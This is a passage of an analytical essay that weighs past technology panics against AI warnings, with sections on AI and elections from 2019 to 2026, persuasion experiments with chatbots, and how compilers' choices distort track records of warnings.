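To lower the 10 percent, he would need to show that important technologies rarely do serious harm. That requires a list of technologies and the damage each one did, which a collection of silly headlines can't provide. The list would have to include the radio station that helped organize a genocide in Rwanda, but also many technologies that did little damage, so the result might still favor him.

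### Were the old fears about the same thing?

Andreessen puts the fear that AI will kill everyone in the same class as the fear of electric lighting. The investor Sarah Guo went further in late 2024, saying that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Nobody seems to have found a serious prediction that trains or electricity would end the world.

Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers insane, and some railways set aside carriages for "insane persons". In New York in 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died on a tangle of overhead wires in front of a crowd, and the public demanded that the companies bury the wires. The doctors were wrong and the New Yorkers had a point, but neither group predicted human extinction. The century printed so much that a search that finds no such prediction is only weak evidence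 that none was made, but people who say these predictions were common should be able to cite one.

A few later fears were on the same scale as the AI warning. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, claiming it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it could not. But some of the most cited AI researchers share the fear about AI, so the people giving that warning know the technology much better. They may still be wrong, but an outsider can't dismiss them by citing a consensus of experts.

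Nanotechnology is a better example for the skeptics. Around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned of arms races in machines built atom by atom. People also feared "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. The center wanted a single international body to control development, and it expected the technology within about ten years. The technology never arrived, because the physics and engineering proved far too hard. Some of the same people now write about AI, including Eric Drexler, who helped make nanotechnology famous. He is fairly moderate about the risks of AI, however.

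People who know a field can spend years worrying about a catastrophe that isn't coming. But the nanotechnology warning failed because nobody could build the machines, so we don't know what the machines would have done. Companies have already built powerful AI systems and keep improving them. A warning about AI could still fail in many ways, for instance if the systems turned out to be easy to control, but it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

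Skeptics also cite the fear that the "Y2K bug" would make computers fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Little went wrong, in large part because programmers had spent years fixing the problem. This makes Y2K the clearest case of an averted harm among the usual examples. However, those programmers knew what to repair, while AI researchers have no comparable agreement about how to make a very capable system safe.

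### Crying wolf about AI itself

Another complaint is that people who warn about AI have already raised false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose said in the same discussion as Guo that people were starting to discount the warnings, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world didn't end. This counts only against forecasters who predicted that those particular systems would end it. Many of the statements that critics cite are requests for regulation, which people can make without predicting an imminent disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043.

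Grady and Castro write that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, had predicted that superhuman machines would end humanity by 2021. He has since repeatedly declined to give dates, so his warning, like Sousa's, has no deadline by which it could be shown wrong.

Some advocates have also asked for strict rules on models that turned out to be fairly harmless. These requests suggest that the advocates overestimated the danger, although they were not strictly failed predictions. It seems fair for the public to trust these advocates a little less afterwards.

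### When the people who build AI raise the alarm

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the heads of the companies that make it, unlike earlier warnings from Sousa and Wertham, who did not build phonographs or publish comics. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that this reverses the classic moral panic. In Cohen's account, outside authorities condemn a group with little power, the "folk devil". With AI, they say, the main promoters of catastrophic risk are executives, chief scientists and investors at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the folk devil is an imaginary, almost human version of the companies' own products.

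They think the alarm works as marketing, because saying a product could destroy civilization implies it is immensely powerful. The alarm also distracts from present harms, such as the strain data centers put on local power grids and water supplies. They think even protesters can help the companies by speaking of "AI" as a single thing with a will of its own.

Andreessen uses "moral panic" to argue against restricting AI companies, while Luccioni and LaCroix use it to argue for holding them to account. The term can serve both arguments because each side decides which fears are out of proportion. Luccioni and LaCroix treat the fear of extinction as exaggerated and the environmental worries as real. They may be right, but the fact that executives voice the fear of extinction does not show that it is exaggerated.

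The marketing theory is somewhat plausible, since a company that warns of its own power may attract investors and shape the rules that govern it. But frightening people about one's own product is an unusual way to sell it. By contrast, Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, spread fear in the 1880s of his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current. Executives also aren't the only people warning about AI. Harris and Raskin don't run AI companies, and more than 25,000 people signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in development.

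A builder's warning is mixed evidence, because builders know more about their systems than Sousa knew about acoustics but also have more to gain from how the public sees those systems. Evidence that outsiders can check, such as test results, therefore deserves more weight than interviews.

### Do later benefits make up for the harm along the way?

LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that print made the Enlightenment possible and also "created 200 years of" religious conflict in Europe. He doubted that anyone today would say print's overall effect was negative. He conceded more than he had to, since nobody has shown that print caused those wars.

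Adding up print's gains and losses over five centuries weighs benefits to some people against the deaths of others. The people who judge print today have inherited science and democracy, while peasants killed by soldiers in the Thirty Years' War got neither. As with value reversal, only the people who benefited are still here to judge.

LeCun also compares a Europe with print to a Europe without it. Sixteenth-century rulers had other choices, including print with more religious toleration. Print could have been well worth having even if most of the killing was avoidable, so a net benefit is no argument against trying to avoid the killing.

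The best reply on LeCun's side is that delay also kills people, which anyone who wants to slow AI down has to take seriously. In the 1790s only about half of German children lived to the age of fifteen, and by 2020 the figure was 99.5 percent. Harari, who gives these numbers, says the improvement would have been impossible without collecting and sharing huge amounts of medical data. If excessive caution had held up that work for fifty years, many more children would have died, and their deaths would not appear on any list of technology panics.

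How much they matter depends on the length of the delay and the size of the danger. The reply fails if the danger is extinction, because nobody would be alive to benefit in the long run. Print never posed that risk, so we can't use its history to judge whether the risk is worth taking.

### Does one bad case make a rule?

Harris and Raskin argue mainly from social media. They say it did great damage, and that by the time people understood this, journalism, elections and children's social lives depended on the platforms. They argue that AI companies are now in a similar race, so society should restrain them before it becomes dependent again.

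The point about dependence is their strongest. Orben, who doubts many fears about technology, gives the same warning about acting late. The claim that an uncoordinated race ends in tragedy is much harder to support from a single case, and the history of radio includes evidence for and against it. The American broadcasters' code that drove Father Coughlin off the air is an example of coordination preventing harm. In Germany, however, coordination took the form of state control, which gave Hitler the whole radio network.

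Harris's argument from incentives is better than the analogy. In an interview with Steven Bartlett, published by The Singju Post, he said that people who know the incentives can know something about the future they are heading toward. This kind of explanation doesn't need many past cases. For example, an engineer who knows why one bridge collapsed can look for the same flaw in another.

Harris's argument depends on chatbots having the same flaw as social media. Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people keep scrolling. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions at a flat price wants its customers to renew, but it pays for the computing power used by each extra answer, so it may have less reason to keep them talking. A company that sells advertising in its chatbot would have incentives closer to TikTok's. Researchers could test Harris's argument by checking whether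 companies train their chatbots to prolong conversations, and whether the companies that depend on advertising do it more.

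## Warnings about AI, elections and persuasion, 2019 to 2026

Warnings about AI and elections are recent enough that anyone can compare the original words with the verdicts, which sometimes came within weeks. Some were about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened. Others were about language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write false stories or argue with voters individually.

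### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and published a much smaller one instead. It feared people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be a mistake. OpenAI did not say that GPT-2 would disrupt an election, and it did not estimate when any of the harms would occur or how large they would be.

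Many researchers mocked OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Critics also pointed out that the world had survived Photoshop. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended OpenAI, replying that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

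OpenAI then published larger and larger versions, and in May it began to call this a "staged release". The first version was 8 percent of the full size and the next about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the full model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported that summer that GPT-2's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles, but that nobody had found any malicious use of the versions already available. OpenAI released the full model in November.

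This is a weak example of an averted harm. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had already replicated the full model, so withholding it could have delayed misuse by some months at most.

Five years later, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put GPT-2 first in a list of AI releases that had set off fears of a wave of misinformation. They called these fears "predictions that have not come to pass" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. That fairly describes some newspaper headlines, but OpenAI had listed possible misuses and had not predicted a wave.

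Some of those misuses have since occurred. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Darren Linvill, who said the copy read so authentically that legitimate outlets published it. The operation closely matches two items on the 2019 list, misleading news articles and impersonation. But the operatives used a far more capable model than GPT-2, which has no known victims. The 2019 warning has therefore come true on a small scale for language models in general, but not for GPT-2.

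### What people predicted for 2024

Countries with more than 41 percent of the world's population were due to vote in 2024, according to Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*. After ChatGPT appeared, many commentators expected a "disinformation nightmare". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. Nancy Gibbs, who directs a center on media and politics at Harvard, said at an event there that history would look back on 2024 as the first AI election, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023).

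The most cited forecast came from the World Economic Forum in January 2024. About 1,500 experts surveyed by the Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks for the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. The Forum added that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies". The ranking covered false information of every kind and ran until January 2026, though people often treat it as a failed prediction about AI fakes in the 2024 elections. It is also hard to score at any date, because it places misinformation, storms and wars on a single scale of severity, and there is no agreed way to compare damage to trust with damage from a flood.

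Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* was more careful. It predicted that AI would escalate existing threats to the 2024 election but was unlikely to create new kinds, which has held up fairly well. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid wrote in August 2024 that AI misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", but that nobody knew how much (Farid and McIsaac, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, 2024). His forecast could hardly be wrong, because a single changed vote would make it true.

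### The verdicts on 2024

The best-known fake of 2024 was a January phone call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. It reached up to 20,000 voters. A street magician made the audio and said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

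Kapoor and Narayanan checked the fears against 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide that the magazine *WIRED* collected during 2024. They found intent to deceive in 39. Nineteen of the other 39 were campaign uses that seemed meant to improve a candidate's materials, for example by translating a speech. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters.

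For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, and the estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that misinformation succeeds mainly among people who already want to believe it, so a larger supply changes little. In a separate collection of US examples by the News Literacy Project, "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing or false captions were seven times as common as AI-made content.

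Kapoor and Narayanan state several limits to their analysis. The list may have many gaps, though another tracker had only 133 entries over a slightly longer period. Four of the 78 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Their argument about demand may apply best to polarized countries with close races, where voters already hear plenty from both sides. They counted only false information, which leaves out accurate but misleading material like the vaccine story that did much harm on Facebook.

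Their list includes only fakes that somebody noticed, and they measured intent and cost, not effects on voters. The cost comparison works well for a single fake, because a consultant who wants one recording can afford an impersonator. It works less well for thousands of different conversations, where human labor is the main expense. They published their data, but they acknowledge that they had a stake in the result because they had predicted that there would be no misinformation apocalypse.

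Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed existing research on the 2024 elections. They concluded that the large effects people had predicted "did not happen" and that traditional influences mattered far more. The main reasons they give are that mass persuasion is difficult, the right audience is hard to reach, and tailoring messages to individuals with AI adds little. They also place the alarm in a cycle of technology panics, similar to the one Orben describes.

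Neither review can rule out a small effect. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, but there was no good way to detect a shift of half a percentage point. Researchers who study radio could compare villages that received a broadcast with villages where a hill blocked the signal, but a deepfake on the internet reaches every district at once, which leaves no unexposed district for comparison.

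### How the "yet" disappeared

The "yet" in Simon and Altay's title limits their verdict to the evidence so far. They dropped the word from the title of their popular version, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, but kept the limit in the text, saying that AI will not upend democracy "anytime soon". Other writers generalized the verdict. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* calls the fears of 2024 a panic in its title and uses the episode to warn against laws that restrict speech.

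Some people judged the warnings before most of the votes had taken place. The Oxford researcher Michael Osborne criticized "AI minimizers" in late 2023, but by April 2024 he was comparing AI's contribution to misinformation with a snowball's contribution to the ocean, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy*. He may have been right, but he could not yet have known, because the American election was still seven months away.

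Linzer and Harper (2025) agreed in *Countdown to the Midterms* that AI had caused no catastrophe in 2024, but wrote that this success "should not be mistaken for stability". They had reason to think 2024 might be unusual, because states had passed laws on deepfakes, regulators had banned AI voices in robocalls, and Google and OpenAI had restricted what their chatbots would say about the election. PolitiFact notes that the fake Biden robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it, and a $6 million fine may be part of the reason nobody did. The fine may therefore have averted a modest harm, though nobody has shown that many more such calls were coming.

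*Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in Taiwan and India, gives another reason for caution. Influencers and political consultants said they often made their use of AI obvious because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, deceptive fakes were rare partly because people feared the consequences, and that fear can change faster than the public's appetite for misinformation. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that American campaign staff also feared a public backlash in 2024, but that many had stopped worrying by the spring of 2026.

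### Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published two sets of experiments on whether talking to a chatbot can change people's political views. Persuasion by chatbot is a different danger from deepfakes, because the chatbot doesn't need to fake anything and voters can know they are talking to a machine.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation was roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a short written message by the same model. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument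 to the individual added less than one point, which supports Simon and Altay's doubts about personalization.

After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the change remained. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The researchers checked 466,769 of these and rated about 19 percent as mostly inaccurate. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The version built for maximum persuasion shifted people's views by about 16 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

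*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, reports experiments with chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 American election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect that earlier researchers had measured for political ads. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, and opposing voters moved by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

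Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones. Newer models may persuade better, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's size affected its persuasiveness less than training it to persuade did, so gains in general ability don't reliably predict gains in persuasiveness.

These are large effects for this field, and they weaken the view that AI can't do much because people are hard to persuade. Using them to credit the people who predicted that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections would be loose vindication, because those people named a different technique and a different year.

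### From an experiment to an election

In the experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation with a chatbot. A campaign would first have to get voters to start one and keep going for several minutes. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

change in average support = share of voters who talk to the chatbot × effect of a conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 5 percent of the other side's voters have the conversation, it moves them by 3.9 points as in the American experiment, and 40 percent of the effect lasts until election day. Average support for the candidate among all the other side's voters then rises by 0.05 × 3.9 × 0.4, or about 0.08 points out of 100. If half of them had the conversation, the rise would be about 0.8 points.

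A shift in support doesn't necessarily change a vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump, so the effect on the result depends on how many people are near the middle. The other side can also use chatbots, which may partly cancel the effect. But even a tiny effect can matter in a very close race, such as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

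Reaching people is therefore the main obstacle, as Kapoor and Narayanan had argued about misinformation. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) said that AI agents would soon call voters to persuade them, but many people hang up on such calls. A company that runs a popular chatbot would have less trouble reaching people, because its users already come to it with questions. There is no good evidence that any company has used a chatbot this way in an election. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently disputed conspiracy theories about elections. But most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

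AI accounts that pretend to be people might not need a willing audience. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* about "swarms" of such accounts, which keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adjust to how people respond. Swarms could be used to make an opinion look more common than it is. Neither the experiments with single conversations nor the list of 78 cases tests this. The researchers thought that swarms could operate on a large scale by the 2028 American presidential election, so their warning, unlike Sousa's, has a rough date for checking it.

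### The midterms of November 2026

Campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 American midterms than in the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* counted 33 AI ads by May 2026, 20 of which had first appeared since the start of April. By early September, campaigns had spent just under $80 million on at least 164 AI ads, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The researchers found these ads through news stories, disclaimers and their own viewing, and said they had certainly missed some. After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

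In Kapoor and Narayanan's list, campaigns mostly used AI to improve their own materials, but in 2026 American campaigns used it almost entirely to attack opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The group Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for ads in which a lifelike copy of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, wore a dress and sang a parody of a show tune. More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

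It is hard to say how many of these ads deceived anyone. Probably few viewers thought Talarico had really sung the song. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people may still dislike a politician after watching him do something bad in a video they know is fake. A Utah Valley University study described in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* found deepfakes about as persuasive as real video. But real political videos usually persuade few people, so equally persuasive deepfakes would usually persuade few people too.

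Two opposite verdicts on AI political ads appeared within weeks of each other. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) was published on 19 October, two weeks before the vote. By the end of November, NPR had published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans had by then suffered heavy losses, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, had won his race.

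Both headlines could be right, since one is about the ads and the other is about their effect. But Talarico's victory doesn't show that the ads failed, because he might have won by more without them. Roosevelt won easily in 1936 even though Coughlin's broadcasts had cost him votes. The result makes the ads look useless in hindsight, but if Talarico had narrowly lost, many people would have blamed the ads with equally little evidence. Researchers could learn more by comparing neighboring television markets where similar voters saw different numbers of AI ads.

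AI companies also set up election "war rooms" to catch abuse, as Newton (2026) reports in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*. At least 29 states had laws on AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne. These efforts may have prevented some deception, but they didn't prevent the ads.

### Real pictures that people call fake

Researchers' warning about the "liar's dividend" came true early. They had said that once people knew about deepfakes, politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as AI. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at an airport, but the crowd was real and numbered in the thousands (Atlantic Council, 2024). The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios in 2026 that the liar's dividend was "the main harm" from AI-made media, greater than the harm from people falling for fakes.

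Nobody has measured how many people such denials convince, and politicians denied real evidence long before AI. The warnings may also have been partly self-fulfilling, because people who have heard for months that they can't trust what they see will find it easier to believe that a real photograph is fake.

### How the scoring date changes the result

The table shows how the main warnings would score on two dates.

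| Warning | At the end of 2024 | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models will help people publish false news under false names | Borne out on a small scale | Borne out on a small scale |
| Politicians will dismiss real images as AI fakes | Borne out | Borne out |
| AI fakes will flood election campaigns | Failed: few known cases | Borne out in the United States |
| AI fakes will decide the elections of 2024 | Failed, as far as anyone can tell | Failed, as far as anyone can tell |
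| Chatbots will change large numbers of votes | Not yet due | Not yet due, but experiments show it is plausible |
| Swarms of AI accounts will distort elections by 2028 | Not yet made | Not yet due |
| AI "will definitely impact" the 2024 election | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |

Four warnings could be scored at the end of 2024. Two had been borne out by then, and three had been by December 2026. The difference is the warning about a flood of fakes, which shows how vague warnings come to look better over time than precise ones. Anyone who predicted the flood for 2024 was wrong despite the ads of 2026, but someone who gave no date can count those ads as a success, and could have kept waiting if they had never appeared.

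The skeptics' forecasts need dates too. Kapoor and Narayanan asked in 2024 whether better technology would eventually make AI disinformation more effective, and answered, "We don't think so." The 2026 ad spending does not refute them, because their forecast was about effects, and nobody has yet shown that the ads changed a result. They set no deadline, so no number of elections without influential fakes could prove them right, though a single election in which fakes clearly mattered would count against them.

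## How much relabeling can change the count, and how to keep a better one

Moving the scoring date by two years turned one failed warning about AI and elections into a success. People who compile old warnings can change a track record much more than that, because they choose which warnings to include and how to label them. Nobody knows what share of past warnings about technology came true, so the simplest way to measure the effect of these choices is to invent a history in which we know that share.

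### One history, two compilations

Suppose critics gave 100 warnings about new technologies, and 30 came true. A writer compiling amusing old fears includes only 20 percent of those 30, or 6, because warnings that came true are seldom amusing. She includes 80 percent of the other 70, or 56. She labels half of the 6, or 3, "vindicated", and wrongly gives the same label to 5 percent of the 56, or 2.8. On average, then, 5.8 of her 62 entries are labeled "vindicated", about 9 percent.

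Another writer compiles ignored warnings. He includes 80 percent of the 30 (24) and 20 percent of the 70 (14). He labels 95 percent of the 24 and 30 percent of the 14 as vindicated. That makes 22.8 plus 4.2, or 27 of his 38 entries, about 71 percent.

The two writers could quote every warning accurately and still report these figures. We can separate the effect of their choices from the effect of their labels:

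| | Amusing old fears | Ignored warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 warnings, correct labels | 30% | 30% |
| All 100 warnings, the writer's labels | 18.5% | 49.5% |
| The writer's selection, correct labels | 9.7% | 63.2% |
| The writer's selection and labels | 9.4% | 71.1% |

With these numbers, selection distorts the count more than mislabeling does. The first writer's labeling errors nearly cancel out, because she misses 3 real successes and adds 2.8 false ones. Correcting every label in her compilation would only raise the share of successes from 9.4 to 9.7 percent, and it wouldn't reveal the cases she left out.

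### Working backward to the true share

If we knew how often a compiler mislabels entries, we could correct for it:

*q* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

- *p* is the share of entries in the compilation that were really borne out.
- *q* is the share that the compiler labels "vindicated".
- *a* is the share of borne-out entries that get this label.
- *b* is the share of the other entries that get it.

Solving for *p* gives:

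*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the amusing fears, this is (0.0935 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or about 0.097, which is 6 entries out of 62. For the ignored warnings, it is (0.7105 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 0.632, which is 24 out of 38. If *a* and *b* are equal, the formula fails, because the labels then have nothing to do with what happened.

A reader can undo the selection by dividing the number of entries in each group by the share of that group the writer included. The first writer's 6 borne-out entries are 20 percent of 30, and her other 56 are 80 percent of 70. The second writer's 24 borne-out entries are 80 percent of 30, and his other 14 are 20 percent of 70. Both calculations give 30 borne-out warnings out of 100.

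Nobody knows *a* or *b* for any real compilation, because finding them requires knowing which entries were borne out. An auditor could estimate them by investigating a random sample of the entries. The inclusion rates are harder to estimate, because estimating them requires a list of the warnings the compiler left out, many of them in old newspapers that no one has searched.

Guessing the values does not work, because small errors change the result too much. Suppose we know everything about the compilation of amusing fears except *b*. We would calculate that 48 percent of all the warnings were borne out if we guessed that *b* was zero, but only 3 percent if we guessed that it was 9 percent.

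### What a count of warnings leaves out

Even a perfect count would be a count of warnings, but someone facing a new technology wants to know how often technologies do serious harm. If every technology attracts warnings, then by Bayes' rule the existence of warnings about AI doesn't move the probability of serious harm from the base rate for technologies.

The count does not determine that base rate. Suppose the 100 invented warnings concerned 20 technologies, with five warnings about each. If the 30 that were borne out were all about the same six technologies, then 30 percent of the technologies caused a harm that somebody had predicted. If the 30 were spread over all 20 technologies, then every technology did.

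A fuller record would also include reassurances, and harms that nobody mentioned beforehand:

| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody warned of it | Borne-out warning | Failed warning |
| Somebody said it would not happen | Failed reassurance | Sound reassurance |
| Nobody mentioned it | Unpredicted harm | Nothing to record |

Compilations of old fears cover only the top row. The witch-hunting manuals belong among the unpredicted harms. Failed reassurances are easy to overlook because people often give them in private, where newspapers are unlikely to report them. In *The Millennium Bug*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working for a bank that was installing new accounting software in 1986. His boss pointed out that the software stored years as two digits and would start to fail in 1999. Senior managers replied that the board had approved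 the plan and it could not be changed. The boss resigned, and the bank later had to "spend a fortune" on the problem.

Anderson also describes a failed warning from the same industry. Computer makers sponsored papers claiming that the average firm could not survive for long without its computers, and this claim helped them sell a second mainframe as a backup. In the early 1990s a bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, but reportedly none went out of business.

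### An audit of alleged false alarms

Nobody seems to have checked a large sample of warnings about media and politics. The closest work is an audit of health and environmental regulation, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Hansen and Tickner later described it in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for a European series on early warnings.

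They searched books, articles and websites, and interviewed experts, for cases that somebody had called unnecessary regulation. They found 88. For each, they consulted reviews by international bodies, then by national agencies, and then, if neither existed, the scientific journals. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. The 88 cases divide as follows:

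| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would create other risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

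The other three false alarms were irradiated food, a corn disease, and the swine flu of 1976.

By this count, 32 percent of the alleged false alarms were real risks. In the invented list of amusing fears, only about 5 percent of the entries labeled as panics had come true, so real compilers may mislabel fears far more often than the invented one did. Many of the 88 cases appear in one list, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen and Tickner cite it for 28 cases and accept only two of them, saccharin and irradiated food, as false alarms.

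However, the figure of 4 in 88 does not measure how often warnings fail, because the audit counts a false alarm only if a regulator acted on it. It therefore excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but a track record of warnings would have to count the claim as a failure.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the audit called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as causes. He seems to have a point. The "real risk" category includes both the flavor enhancer monosodium glutamate and the ozone layer. The audit also requires high confidence to call a risk unreal but only a hazard and some exposure to call it real, which biases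 the results toward real risks.

Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases somewhat differently. The 32 uncertain cases alone could greatly change the share of real risks. Of the 64 cases classed as real risks, false alarms or uncertain, 44 percent would be real if all the uncertain risks turned out to be harmless, and 94 percent if they all turned out to be harmful.

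The chapter concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, but the evidence does not support that comparison. The case studies in the first volume of the series were all ignored warnings, so the comparison is between two compilations with different rules for inclusion. That volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, and no suitable ones emerged, but that is a weak test. The chapter also notes that slow procedures and court challenges make it hard for regulators to act on uncertain hazards. If so, many false alarms never lead to regulation, and counting regulatory mistakes would miss them.

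Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* uses a better list, 31 cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless on public controversies between 1948 and 1971. These cases were included because they caused controversy at the time, not because the warnings later looked foolish or prescient. According to Resources' review of Mazur's book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Even if we treat the 31 cases as a random sample, the valid share of 58 percent has a margin of error of about 17 points.

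Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished the two groups early on. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions than from government agents or campaigners. They were also more likely to appear when the news was not already full of other health threats. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be valid as the rest. This counts against Goode's suggestion that wild language is a clue that a fear is out of proportion, though Mazur studied health scares, not media scares.

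Auditors can still disagree about a single case. In 1959 Americans feared that a weedkiller had contaminated cranberries and could cause cancer. The American Council on Science and Health calls the episode an unfounded scare, and Resources describes the alarm as false, but Hansen and Tickner classify it as undecided.

### Y2K and the dispute over averted harm

The Y2K bug is the usual example of an averted harm. Organizations worldwide spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on it, and people still disagree about how much would have broken on 1 January 2000 if they hadn't.

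In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) argues that the repairs prevented serious failures. He led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he has a reputation to defend, but his examples are specific. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. A Swedish nuclear plant ran the same kind of test in 1998, and the reactor shut down. Visa found that 10 percent of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

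Engineers also missed some errors. From January 2000, a program used in nine British hospitals got women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome.

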